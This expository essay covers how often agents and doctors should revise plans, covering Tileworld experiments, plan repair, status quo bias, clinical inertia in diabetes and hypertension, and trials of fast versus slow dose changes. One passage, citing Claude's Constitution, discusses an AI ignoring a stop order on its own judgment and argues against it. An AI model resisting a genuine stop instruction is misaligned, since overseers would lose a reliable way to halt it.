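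Remer, Gu and colleagues note in *Management strategies following slightly out-of-range INRs* that American College of Chest Physicians guidelines suggest keeping the dose the same after a slightly out-of-range INR and testing again within two weeks. An AI system that recalculates the ideal dose from each new reading would go against this advice unless its designers built in a similar rule or gave it the earlier readings.

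### How often an agent should reconsider

For an AI agent carrying out a task, even thinking about a change takes time. Suppose a plan has ten moves, each move takes one unit of time, and planning takes two. An agent that plans once finishes in 12 units, while one that replans before every move needs 30. But if the goal disappears after the first move, the agent that planned once wastes the other nine moves, while the one that replans finds out at once.

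In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff measured this trade-off using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and later vanish. "Bold" agents carried out a whole plan before reconsidering, while "cautious" ones reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and compared each agent's score with the total available.

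The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent their time confirming plans that were still good. Fast change favoured the cautious agents, which noticed when a hole had gone or a nearer one had appeared. Longer planning times helped the bold agents. A bold agent also improved if it reconsidered whenever its target hole vanished. This suggests that reconsidering on a fixed schedule is often the wrong design, and that an agent can instead keep to its plan while watching for the few events that would defeat it.

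Fritz and McIlraith (2007) developed this idea for plans meant to be optimal. They observed that when the world differed from what a planner had predicted, the usual practice was to abandon the plan and make a new one, often unnecessarily. Their approach first checks whether the difference affects the plan's optimality. A delivery van doesn't need a new route because of an accident on a road it has already left, but it may need one if a faster road ahead has just reopened, even though the old route still works.

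Language-model agents also have to choose how often to plan. Davide Paglieri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, found that making agents plan before every action took a lot of computation and lowered their performance on long tasks, while never planning also limited performance. When they trained agents to decide for themselves when to plan in Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft, the agents learned from less experience and consistently achieved more complex goals. As in the Tileworld experiments, more frequent reconsideration was not always better. The best frequency in a game may not carry over to office work, where a bad step can be harder to undo.

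### Repairing a plan or making a new one

Once an agent has good reason to change its plan, it can adapt the old one or make a new one from its present situation. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compares these two approaches. It defines stability as the similarity between the new plan and the old one, measured by counting the actions that appear in only one of them. If a van with twelve stops swaps one stop for another, the plans differ by two actions. A fresh plan might visit all twelve in a different order and by different roads.

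Fox and colleagues built a plan repair method on LPG, an existing planning program. In their experiments, it produced more stable plans than planning from scratch and did so more efficiently. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) starts from this finding and compares repair methods for hierarchical planners, which break a large task into smaller ones. In settings such as warehouses and military operations, a plan often fails because an outside event or another agent's action has removed something that a later step needs, though the rest of the plan may still be sound.

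Stability is valuable mainly because other people rely on the plan. Customers have been staying home at the agreed times, and a supervisor who approved twelve stops can check one replacement far more quickly than a new schedule. A planner that minimizes only driving time will not account for the disruption to customers or the supervisor's extra work.

In the worst case, repairing a plan takes as much computation as making one from scratch. A stable plan can also be a poor one. If five roads close in turn and the planner adds a detour for each, the final route can be much longer than a fresh one, even though each repair was reasonable. To guard against this, the agent can occasionally compare the repaired plan with a fresh one and switch only if the improvement outweighs the disruption.

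### Stopping halfway

Whether a switch is worthwhile also depends on how much of the task is done. Suppose an agent is converting a company's database by a method that takes ten hours. After six hours, it discovers another method that takes only six, but it would first need an hour to undo its work. Finishing the current plan would take four more hours and switching would take seven, so the agent should carry on, even though the second method would have been four hours faster from the start.

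The comparison counts only future hours, so it avoids the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing because of what one has already spent. If the other method needed two hours, including the time to undo existing work, the agent should switch, even though it would lose six hours of work.

Abandoning the conversion might be worse than either. With half the records in the new format, programs that expect a single format will fail on the other half. Partial adjustment makes sense only if every point between the current plan and the optimum is at least tolerable, and here a half-finished conversion is the worst outcome. For the same reason, Sweden switched the whole country from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight in 1967.

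Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the behaviour the company intends. The constitution says that Claude should ideally raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it midway, because an incomplete action can do more harm than finishing or never starting. It compares this to a surgeon with doubts about an operation, who should decline to perform it rather than stop partway through.

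The rule is part of a wider argument for caution. Askell and colleagues point out that Claude often has limited knowledge of the situation, can't always check what it is told, and may be the target of deception. If departing from what people want seems justified, they prefer the most cautious option available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. But when a doubt arises only after the work is half done, declining to continue may do more harm than continuing. In the database example, the agent could finish the table it is working on, leave the data in a usable state and then ask. This causes little delay if someone is available to answer, but much more if the agent is working overnight.

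When Anthropic itself genuinely asks Claude to pause or stop, however, it wants Claude to comply and to express any disagreement openly rather than ignore the instruction, because stopping is rarely harmful and the ability to stop a model is an important safety mechanism. This is consistent with the surgeon comparison, since "rarely" allows for exceptions. Stopping a database conversion could do damage, and an agent can warn of that, but if it judged for itself when a stop order was too harmful to follow, its overseers would have no reliable way to halt it.

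### Telling a transition cost from status quo bias

People can defend almost any refusal to change by pointing to the cost of changing. That defence is sometimes sound, but sometimes they simply prefer what they have. Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They describe an experiment in which people chose how to invest an inheritance. An investment became much more popular when participants read that much of the money was already in it, even though they also read that the tax and commission on any change were insignificant.

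They also cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with much less reliable service. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% kept their unreliable service and 5.8% chose the reliable one. Some customers may have had a service that suited them, but it is hard to believe that so many in both groups did.

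The reversal test is a way to check for status quo bias. When people think that increasing some quantity would make things worse, we ask them whether decreasing it would too. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present value is a local optimum, better than anything close to it on either side. Few values are, so they should explain why this one would be. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

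There is sometimes good reason to think the present value is close to the best one. Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution may have done this for the ratio of heart size to body size. A similar argument supports a dose that a doctor reached by adjusting it and checking the response, but not a dose that nobody has reviewed since the patient left hospital. Transition costs can justify staying put even if the present value isn't the best, as in Bostrom and Ord's example of the United States' reluctance to adopt the metric system. Uncertainty about the outcome can justify it only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains.

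Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that their reversal test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. The test is therefore better at showing that refusing a small adjustment is unreasonable than at supporting a jump. Clarke (2016) argues that the test needs modifying, that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof, and that it is useful in fewer circumstances than they claimed.

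Suppose a patient on warfarin has had an average INR of 2.05 for six months, with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 43% of the readings fall below the target range, too many to be occasional odd results. A model recommends a dose about 10% higher and predicts that this would raise the average to 2.3 and cut the share of low readings to about 16%, with only 1% too high. The doctor prefers to keep the current dose. A lower dose would clearly be no better, since even more readings would be too low. So the doctor has to explain why 2.05 should be the best average for this patient. The obvious answer is that it isn't, but changing the dose is a nuisance and carries some risk.

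Bostrom and Ord have a second version, the double reversal test, for this answer. Suppose the patient starts eating far more green vegetables, whose vitamin K counteracts warfarin, and the doctor raises the dose by 10% to keep the average at 2.05. A year later the patient returns to the old diet, and the average rises to 2.3 without anyone changing the dose. The doctor presumably wouldn't cut the dose to bring it back to 2.05. If so, the doctor agrees that 2.3 is better, and the only remaining objection to the model's advice is the inconvenience of one change of dose and perhaps two extra blood tests. That is a good reason to refuse if the treatment ends in a fortnight, but not if the patient will take warfarin for years.

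## Treatment inertia: the harm of changing too late

A doctor who keeps the same warfarin dose after one odd reading usually has good reason to. Leaving a treatment unchanged for years while a patient's blood sugar or blood pressure stays too high is much harder to defend. Phillips, Branch and colleagues (2001) named this problem in *Clinical inertia* and defined it as the failure of health care providers to start or intensify treatment when indicated. They had in mind conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, which often have no symptoms, so patients have little reason to ask for a change.

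According to *The concept and definition of therapeutic inertia in hypertension in primary care*, the original idea of inertia covered only risk factors, and only where doctors had a clear target, good evidence for reaching it, effective treatments and well-publicised guidelines. The doctor also had to have recognised the problem, so a missed diagnosis was a different kind of mistake.

Many authors now also count failure to reduce treatment as inertia, as Seidu, Asong and colleagues do in *Therapeutic Inertia Among Individuals With Uncontrolled Type 2 Diabetes*. An example is leaving an elderly patient who has lost weight on their old dose of insulin, which now pushes their blood sugar too low. But *Clinical inertia in cardiovascular risk management*, a Spanish study with data from 2024 and 2025, still counts only failures to start or intensify treatment. Nearly all the studies that follow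 do the same, so we can't use them to estimate how often doctors leave patients on too much treatment.

### How long patients wait

In type 2 diabetes, doctors usually judge treatment by HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. A common target is below 7%. Patients generally start on one oral drug, and their doctors add a second, a third or insulin if HbA1c stays too high.

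The most quoted delays come from *Clinical Inertia in People With Type 2 Diabetes* (Khunti, Wolden and colleagues, 2013). The study used British general practice records to follow 81,573 people who began taking one, two or three oral drugs between 2004 and 2006, until April 2011. The table gives the median time from the first HbA1c at or above a threshold until a doctor added another oral drug or insulin, and the percentage of patients who had received such an addition by the end of follow-up.

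| Oral drugs already taken | HbA1c 7% or more | HbA1c 7.5% or more | HbA1c 8% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.2 years (71.5%) | 1.5 years (74.5%) | 1.1 years (75.8%) |
| Two | over 7.2 years (45.2%) | over 7.2 years (49.2%) | 6.3 years (50.3%) |
| Three | over 7.1 years (17.5%) | over 6.1 years (20.6%) | over 6.0 years (22.0%) |

For patients on one drug, the median time to a second oral drug alone was 2.9, 1.9 and 1.6 years at the three thresholds.

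The "more than seven years" figure therefore applies to people already on two or three drugs, and it means that fewer than half of them had received another by the end of the study. It doesn't mean that the typical patient had high blood sugar for seven years. The study also stopped counting time when a patient's HbA1c fell below the threshold without a new drug, and the method appears to count those patients as never intensified. Khunti and colleagues did not count dose increases either, because they could not identify them in the records. A doctor who doubled a patient's metformin therefore appears in these figures as having done nothing, even though that kind of small adjustment might be the best advice.

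*Clinical Inertia in the Management of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Almigbal, Alzarah and colleagues, 2023) repeats the seven-year figure but describes it as the time from starting one, two or three drugs to adding another. This measures inertia poorly because it includes patients whose blood sugar was well controlled and who needed no additional drug.

Similar records can give a shorter delay if people whose treatment was never intensified are left out. *Delay in treatment intensification increases the risks of cardiovascular events* (Paul, Klein and colleagues, 2015) also used British general practice data. Among 23,101 people whose HbA1c stayed at 7% or more for two years after diagnosis, it reports a median of 17 months to a second oral drug or insulin. This median excludes the 26% who never received either. Only 47% of the full group received one within two years, so the median for everyone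 is a little over two years, close to the 2.2 years in the table.

The other cohorts that Almigbal and colleagues reviewed had delays of roughly one to one and a half years. In one, patients spent an average of 12.6 months with an HbA1c above 7%, or 8.4 months above 8%. In another, the median delay was 17.1 months for patients with an HbA1c of 8.0 to 9.9%, and 10.1 months for those above 10%. Doctors act sooner when the reading is worse, but ten months is still a long time to spend above 10%.

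Patients can miss their treatment target even after their doctor acts. *A Retrospective Analysis of Therapeutic Inertia in Type 2 Diabetes* covers almost 28,000 American patients. About half met the definition of inertia after six months, and just over 10% did after two years. Doctors had taken some recorded action for 90% of the patients, yet 44% had still not reached their target after two years. Some of the treatment changes may have been too small, and some patients probably didn't take their new drug.

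### Does delay cause heart attacks and strokes?

Paul and colleagues then compared cardiovascular events between patients who received a second drug or insulin early and those who received it late. Their abstract reports that a one-year delay raised the risk of a heart attack, stroke or heart failure by 62%. That figure combines the effects of delay and high blood sugar, because the comparison group consisted of patients whose HbA1c had stayed below 7% for a year and who received intensified treatment within that year.

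Against the same comparison group, patients with an HbA1c of 7% or more had a hazard ratio of 1.24 if their doctors intensified treatment within a year and 1.62 if their doctors took longer. (A hazard ratio is the event rate in one group divided by the rate in another.) Delay was therefore associated with a hazard about 31% higher (1.62/1.24). At a threshold of 7.5% the two ratios are 1.33 and 1.50, a difference of only 13%, and for stroke alone there is no difference. If delay itself caused the harm, the difference should be larger in patients with higher blood sugar, but it is smaller.

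Another problem is that Paul and colleagues began counting events only when treatment was intensified. Suppose two people are diagnosed at 60, and one gets a second drug within months while the other waits until 64. The second person's count starts at 64, but the analysis adjusts for age at diagnosis, so some of the risk of being four years older may look like an effect of the delay. But a heart attack at 63, during the wait, isn't counted, which makes delay look safer.

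Starting both counts at diagnosis wouldn't solve this, because only people who survive long enough to be treated late can be in the late group (epidemiologists call the resulting error immortal time bias). It would be fairer to start at the first high reading and compare outcomes under a rule of acting within a month with outcomes under a rule of waiting a year.

Doctors also choose whom to treat promptly. In the same study, among people with an HbA1c above 7.5% for a year, those with cardiovascular disease had half the odds of getting more treatment, and those over 70 had 30% lower odds. Paul and colleagues adjusted for age and recorded disease, but such records contain little information about how frail someone is.

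*Overcoming Therapeutic Inertia in Type 2 Diabetes Care* (McCoy and O'Connor, 2021) describes a study of older American veterans that shows how strong this selection could be. Patients whose diabetes treatment was stepped up when they left hospital were 45% less likely to die in the next 30 days. The study's investigators attributed this to confounding, since doctors probably intensified treatment in patients they expected to live. McCoy and O'Connor suggest that closer follow-up or better recovery could also explain it. If selection can produce a 45% difference in a month, it could easily produce a 31% difference over several years.

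The effect looks smaller in randomised trials. Paul and colleagues cite a combined analysis of four large trials in which tighter blood sugar control reduced major cardiovascular events by 9%. Most of those patients had been diabetic for years, and treating people soon after diagnosis may do more good. Even so, a one-year delay seems very unlikely to do three times as much harm as several years of looser control.

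*Time to Treatment Intensification to Reduce Diabetes-Related Complications* (Kaewbut, Kosachunhanun and colleagues, 2022), a smaller Thai study of 686 patients, found an even stranger pattern. Patients with a delay of up to six months had 2.35 times the hazard of diabetic kidney disease of those with no delay, but patients with a longer delay showed no significant difference. Only 53 patients were in the short-delay group, so chance is a plausible explanation. Kaewbut and colleagues nevertheless recommend intensifying treatment immediately, which goes further than these results justify.

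*Effect of Clinical Inertia on Diabetes Complications* found no significant link between inertia and cardiovascular complications, and suggested that uncontrolled blood sugar might explain Paul and colleagues' earlier result. That explanation wouldn't make delay harmless, because delay would do harm mainly by prolonging high blood sugar.

### The evidence on blood pressure

The case is stronger for high blood pressure. In 2015, Xu and colleagues published a study of 88,756 British patients, which Xu's thesis, *Optimal Systolic Blood Pressure Target, Time-to-Intensification and Time-to-Follow-up*, describes in full. They used ten years of each patient's records to determine how that patient's doctors behaved, including the lowest systolic pressure (the upper of the two numbers) at which they had added a drug or raised a dose. They then counted 9,985 deaths and acute cardiovascular events over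 a median of about three years of follow-up.

The event rate was lowest among patients whose doctors took less than 1.4 months on average to act on a pressure above this threshold. Compared with that group, the rate was 12% higher with an average delay of 1.4 to 4.7 months, 23% higher at 4.7 to 8.7 months, 19% higher at 8.7 to 15.3 months and 25% higher beyond that. Most of the increase therefore comes in the first nine months. The rate was also 18% higher when the next blood pressure reading came more than 2.7 months after a change in treatment than when it came at about three to four weeks. After a small change, doctors need another reading to know whether a second change is needed.

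Acting at a threshold in the 150s rather than the 140s made no clear difference (hazard ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.10), but the hazard ratio rose to 1.21 for the 160s, 1.42 for the 170s and 1.69 for 180 and above.

Separating the years of treatment from the years in which outcomes were counted avoids the starting-time problem in the diabetes study. But everyone had to stay alive and registered for at least ten years, so the results exclude patients whom delay killed in the first decade. Xu argues that the main remaining biases would make the differences look smaller than they are. Some would, but a practice that is slow to raise doses may also be slow to treat cholesterol or help people stop smoking, which would make delay look more harmful than it is.

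The thesis also cites Syst-Eur, a randomised trial that compared blood pressure drugs with placebo in older people. When the trial ended, the placebo group was offered the drugs too. Patients treated from the start had fewer strokes and cardiovascular complications than those treated later. Because the trial assigned patients at random, doctors' choices can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that a long delay in starting treatment does harm, but the trial didn't measure the effect of waiting three months to raise a dose.

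### When leaving treatment alone is right

Dario Giugliano and Katherine Esposito argued in a 2011 article, "Clinical inertia as a clinical safeguard", that a doctor's reluctance to intensify treatment can protect patients from overtreatment. For example, the veterans in the hospital study had been admitted for problems unrelated to diabetes, and intensifying their diabetes drugs doubled the rate of severe low blood sugar over the next 30 days. A year later their HbA1c was no better than that of the other patients. Many patients in an earlier study of the same population would have been better off without a change in treatment. According to McCoy and O'Connor, that study found that 49% of patients whose treatment was intensified had a limited life expectancy or had already reached their own target.

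Some apparent inertia is a sound decision about a doubtful case. *Barriers to Optimal Clinician Guideline Adherence* (Lu, Arowojolu and colleagues, 2024) examined the records of 100 patients with markedly raised blood pressure, averaging 166/88, who got no new drug for it. Of these patients, 36 had cancer. Commenting on the study in *Poor Physician Adherence to Clinical Guidelines in Hypertension*, Burnier accepts that it is right not to treat when the diagnosis is unconfirmed or a more serious illness comes first, but objects that nothing happened between two visits about six weeks apart. This distinction seems right, because a doctor who suspects that a high reading is a fluke can arrange home measurements, which give the decision to wait an end date.

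Patients also refuse treatment. Burnier quotes an estimate by Phillips and colleagues that doctors' inertia accounts for about 75% of failures to intensify treatment and patients' refusal or resistance for about 25%. *Clinical inertia in general practice, a matter of debate* cites a split of 50% due to providers, 30% to patients and 20% to the health system. These estimates are rough, and the causes overlap, since a patient may refuse insulin because a doctor who had only seven minutes explained it badly.

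Readings close to the target are the hardest to classify. Phillips and colleagues counted "target almost reached" among the soft reasons doctors use to avoid acting, and Almigbal and colleagues report that inertia is much more common when HbA1c is between 7 and 8%. *Clinical inertia in asthma* describes a study in which doctors received an alert if a patient's home blood pressure averaged too high over two weeks. More than half said they had not intensified treatment because they judged the pressure acceptable. A two-week average is much less likely than a single reading to be high by chance, so expecting it to fall on its own isn't a good reason to wait. But Xu's results give grounds for calling the decision a mistake if the average was 172, and little ground if it was 152.

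The usual reply to the safeguard argument is that treatment has become safer. Nearly all the veterans who were given a new diabetes drug received insulin or a sulfonylurea, and both can cause low blood sugar. McCoy and O'Connor point out that guidelines now favour SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists, two newer classes of drug, for many patients with heart or kidney disease. They think the veterans might well have had fewer episodes of low blood sugar, hospital admissions and deaths on these drugs. This is a prediction about patients who never took them, but it is reasonable, and it weakens any general argument for waiting that is based on the dangers of older treatments.

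Caution about one drug can also keep doctors from trying others. *Breaking Therapeutic Inertia With Alirocumab in an 80-Year-Old Patient With Severe Hypercholesterolemia* describes a patient with heart disease and very high cholesterol who had suffered severe muscle breakdown on a statin. The patient's doctors were right not to prescribe statins again, but they hadn't prescribed any of the newer alternatives either.

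### What a model learns from slow doctors

An AI system trained on such records learns from the delays as well as from the good decisions. Take the patients in the table who were on two oral drugs with an HbA1c of 8% or more, half of whom had received a further drug after 6.3 years. If doctors reviewed them every three months and were equally likely to act each time, they added a drug at about 2.7% of reviews. (The true rate among those who stayed above 8% was probably higher, since some patients improved on their own.)

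A model that copied these doctors perfectly would recommend a new drug at 2.7% of reviews, and its patients would wait just as long. A model that always recommended the doctors' most common choice would be worse. It would never recommend a new drug, because "no change" is the most common choice at every review.

A rule that keeps the model close to existing practice might not prevent treatment inertia. A policy of never adding a drug has a KL divergence of only 0.03 from the doctors' behaviour, while a policy of always adding one has a divergence of 3.6. A designer who treats a small divergence as safe would accept the first policy and reject the second, even if most of these patients needed more treatment.

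A model can stay fairly close to current practice and still improve on it. If it recommended a new drug at 10% of reviews, the median wait would fall from 6.3 years to about 1.6, for a divergence of only 0.06. The records also contain many examples of prompt treatment to learn from, since a fifth of the patients in Xu's study had doctors who acted within 1.4 months on average. Inertia therefore differs from the jump to 0.786 of norepinephrine, which had few similar cases in the records. A developer could use the guidelines or the doctors who act soonest as the baseline, instead of the average of all doctors.

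But making every treatment change sooner would also remove sound decisions to wait, and the records often lack the information a model would need to distinguish those decisions from inertia. If a patient refuses insulin at four visits, the data may show only four visits with no new prescription. A model trained to imitate those visits could fail to recommend insulin to a similar patient who would have accepted it, while a model trained to correct them could recommend it a fifth time to the patient who has already refused.

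## How fast to change a treatment: trials of gradual and rapid adjustment

People call a change of treatment abrupt when the step is large, when steps follow one another quickly, or when nobody checks the response in between. A doctor can vary each of these separately. *Association between weight/body mass index and insulin dose requirements in gestational diabetes* describes a protocol in which women who develop high blood sugar in pregnancy start on 14 units of insulin a night and add 4 units each day that their fasting blood sugar is above target. The steps are small but close together, and each woman measures her blood sugar before every increase. After a week she could be on 42 units, three times her starting dose.

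A doctor who raised the dose from 14 to 42 units at a single weekly appointment would match the average speed of daily 4-unit increases. But a woman who needed only 26 units would get 16 too many, whereas with daily increases she would reach 26 at the third one and stop there.

Frequent steps lose some of this advantage if they come faster than the drug takes effect. Suppose a woman on 14 units needs 25, and half of the remaining effect appears each day. If she adds 4 units every morning, her blood sugar reaches the target on day four, but by then she is on 30 units and her blood sugar is still falling. If she waits four days between increases, she stops at 26 units, but reaches that dose only eight days after the first increase.

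Most studies of rapid treatment adjustment changed the step size, the interval and the monitoring together, or changed the goal of treatment as well. This makes it hard to tell which change caused the harm or benefit.

### The deaths in ACCORD

The best-known warning against aggressive treatment is ACCORD (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes), a randomised trial in 10,251 people who had lived with type 2 diabetes for about ten years. The intensive group aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0%, close to normal, and the standard group for 7.0 to 7.9%. According to *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, the median fell from 8.1% to 6.4% in the intensive group and to 7.5% in the standard group. The intensive group reached 6.4% within a year.

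The investigators stopped the intensive treatment early, after about three and a half years, because 257 people in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group (counts from MDedge). Those are death rates of about 5.0% and 4.0%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about four times in a hundred, so the result is fairly strong but not overwhelming.

The trial can't show whether the speed of the fall in blood sugar caused the extra deaths, because it randomised patients to a target and the speed followed from that target. The intensive group also gained more weight, and far more of its patients had severe low blood sugar (16.2% against 5.1%). *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, a 2026 review, treats low blood sugar as the likely explanation. *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* calls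 this biologically plausible but points out that low blood sugar may only be a sign of frailty in patients who were more likely to die anyway. NEJM Journal Watch reports that few of the deaths were attributable to low blood sugar, and that the excess risk was confined to some of the intensively treated patients. If a rapid fall were dangerous in itself, the harm would probably have been more widespread.

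Two similar trials give some indirect evidence. In ADVANCE, the intensive group also ended at 6.4% but started at only 7.2%, and deaths were 7% lower than with standard treatment, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the idea that a bigger or faster fall is more dangerous. But in VADT, the intensive group came down further than in ACCORD, from 9.5% to 6.9%, and deaths were only 6.5% higher than with standard treatment, which could also be due to chance. With 1,791 patients, VADT was too small to rule out an increase like ACCORD's.

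ACCORD is therefore good evidence against aiming for near-normal blood sugar in people like its participants, but it provides little evidence about how fast to approach a safer target. To test that, investigators would have to give everyone the same target and randomise the time taken to reach it.

### Eyes that get worse before they get better

High blood sugar damages the small vessels of the retina. Lowering it protects them in the long run, but lowering it rapidly can make the damage worse at first. The best evidence comes from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), which randomised people with type 1 diabetes to intensive or conventional insulin treatment. *Role of Systemic Factors in Improving the Prognosis of Diabetic Retinal Disease* reports that 13.1% of 711 intensively treated patients had early worsening at six or twelve months, compared with 7.6% of 728 on conventional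 treatment. The risk was higher in people who started with a high HbA1c, whose HbA1c fell by more than 2 points, or who already had more severe eye disease.

The worsening had reversed by 18 months, and none of these patients suffered serious loss of sight, according to *Mechanism of worsening diabetic retinopathy with rapid lowering of blood glucose*. A system that monitored the retina and backed off at the first sign of harm would have abandoned a treatment that was going to help. Feedback is useful only when the early and eventual responses to a treatment go in the same direction, or when someone knows that they differ.

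It is less clear that going slower would have prevented the early harm. *Retinal Outcomes in Diabetes*, another 2026 review, reports that early worsening is most strongly linked to the size and speed of the fall in HbA1c. But the people with the largest falls generally started with the highest blood sugar, which may already have damaged their eyes. Estimates of how often early worsening happens range from 3.3% to 47% across 19 studies, and researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a rapid fall.

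The problem has also occurred with automated treatment. *Worsening of diabetic retinopathy with initiation of an automated insulin delivery system* describes a patient whose eye disease progressed after starting on a pump that adjusts its own insulin delivery. The case report leaves open whether a slower improvement would have been safer, and argues that the long-term benefits of such systems outweigh the early risk. One case can't show that the pump was responsible, but it does suggest a gap in any safeguard that limits only the dose. A pump makes many tiny adjustments, but blood sugar can still fall quickly, and the retina is exposed to the blood sugar rather than the dose. For a patient with existing eye disease, it would make more sense to examine the eyes first and to limit the monthly fall in average blood sugar.

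### Cutting opioid doses

The usual advice with opioid painkillers is to reduce the dose, and the reason to do it slowly is that the body has become tolerant of the drug. None of the main studies is randomised.

The most influential study is *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* (Agnoli, Xing and colleagues, 2021), which covers 113,618 Americans who had taken a stable, fairly high dose of opioids for a year. Patients counted as tapering once their average daily dose had fallen by at least 15% within a 60-day window (HealthDay, *Opioid Tapering Tied to Higher Risk for Overdose, Mental Health Crisis*, 2021). Tapering was associated with 2.28 times the rate of mental health crises, or 4.3 more for every 100 patients followed for a year.

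Agnoli and colleagues also found that each extra 10 percentage points in a patient's fastest monthly dose reduction was associated with a 9% higher rate of overdose and an 18% higher rate of mental health crisis. If those ratios hold across the range, a patient whose dose fell by 50% in a month would have about 1.4 times the overdose rate of one whose dose fell by 10%, and nearly twice the rate of mental health crises. Every speed above 10% a month, not just the fastest, carried more risk than the slowest category.

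*Trends and Rapidity of Dose Tapering Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioid Therapy* reports that in 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended cutting the dose by about 10% a week, or more slowly after long use. Four such cuts lower the dose by 34% in a month, which is well above Agnoli's slowest category. Patients had tolerated that pace well, but they had chosen to taper and specialist clinics were monitoring them closely. The same pace may be much harder on someone whose doctor imposes it and next sees them in three months.

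Doctors may also taper because they have seen signs of misuse or distress, in which case the crisis and the taper have a common cause. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, found that overdose or withdrawal was 57% more frequent one to two years after a taper began than before it, and mental health crises were 52% more frequent. Comparing patients with their earlier selves accounts for fixed differences between people, but not for a decline that was already under way when the doctor decided to cut the dose.

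Other cohorts disagree, and not in a way that supports a simple rule of "slower is safer":

- *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* covers 199,836 patients. It found a small absolute increase in overdose or suicide with tapering, but no significant difference between stopping abruptly and staying on a stable dose.
- *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* looked at people new to long-term high doses. Those whose doctors began tapering within three months had fewer overdoses, and an initial reduction of 20 to 40% went with a 60% lower risk.
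- *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, from British Columbia, found no link between tapering and overdose in people without opioid use disorder. About 70% of its patients were on lower doses than anyone in Agnoli's study, and it counted smaller reductions.

Time on the drug may explain part of the disagreement, since someone who has taken a high dose for years has more tolerance to lose than someone who reached it three months ago. If so, how long the patient has followed the current plan matters as well as the size of the change. CDC (2022) cites another study in which lasting discontinuation was associated with about half the overdose risk, and a varying dose with a higher risk. If the second association is causal, a system that lowers the dose, raises it after a bad week and lowers it again could do more harm than one that makes a single decision and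 sticks to it.

### Full doses in two weeks

STRONG-HF provides the clearest trial evidence for changing treatment quickly. It enrolled 1,078 people in hospital with acute heart failure who were not yet on the best doses of three kinds of drug: beta-blockers (which reduce the heart's workload), renin–angiotensin inhibitors (which relax blood vessels) and mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists (which block a hormone that makes the body retain salt). Doctors often raise these doses over many months, and many patients never reach the full dose, an example of the treatment inertia described earlier.

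The trial randomised patients to usual care or to a much faster schedule. *High-intensity care for GDMT titration* reports that treatment in the fast group started before discharge, with the aim of reaching full doses two weeks after discharge. These patients came back four times in the first two months. At these visits, according to *Decongestion in Acute Heart Failure*, doctors examined them and ran blood tests that included NT-proBNP, a marker of strain on the heart.

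Within 180 days, 15.2% of the fast group had died or returned to hospital with heart failure, compared with 23.3% in usual care (risk ratio 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.86). Fast adjustment therefore avoided one death or readmission for about every 12 patients. The trial's safety board stopped it early because the benefit was evident. Early stopping tends to exaggerate an effect, so the true benefit may be somewhat smaller. *Emirates consensus recommendations on cardiovascular risk management in type 2 diabetes* notes that serious adverse events were no more common in the fast group than in usual care.

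Two weeks was the fastest pace the protocol allowed, and whether a patient could keep to it depended on test results. *Evolving Decongestion Strategies in the Management of Acute Heart Failure* explains that when a patient's NT-proBNP rose, the protocol called for more diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) and a slower increase in the other drugs. Many patients did not reach the full doses. After 90 days, 49% of the fast group were on the full dose of a beta-blocker and 55% were on the full dose of a renin–angiotensin inhibitor, compared with 4% and 2% in usual care. Patients with low blood pressure or more severe symptoms were less likely to reach the targets.

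STRONG-HF doesn't support starting everyone on full doses and seeing them again in three months, because nobody in the trial received that treatment. The fast group also had more visits, and a doctor who sees a patient four times in two months has more chances to notice fluid building up, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from the drugs.

The trial also aimed for doses that guidelines already recommended, so the doctors only had to find out how quickly each patient could reach them. A model that recommends full doses to a patient taking none could be right about the target and still be wrong about what the patient should take next. When a model's estimated optimum rests on few similar patients, as the 0.786 for norepinephrine probably did, the target is uncertain too.

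### Software that adjusts insulin

Insulin suits frequent adjustment because the right dose changes over time. In *Insulin therapy for type 2 diabetes*, Hodish (2018) argues that a patient's requirement never stops changing. Hodish worked for the company behind one of the dosing devices, but if the claim is right, even a jump to exactly today's best dose would leave the patient on an outdated dose soon afterward.

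*Automated insulin dosing guidance to optimise insulin management* (Bergenstal, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) tested d-Nav, a handheld meter that measures blood sugar and works out the next dose. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested a smart speaker that asked patients each day about their fasting blood sugar and told them what dose to take. The AI handled only the conversation, while fixed rules based on professional guidelines determined the dose. Each patient's clinician approved the starting dose and the target.

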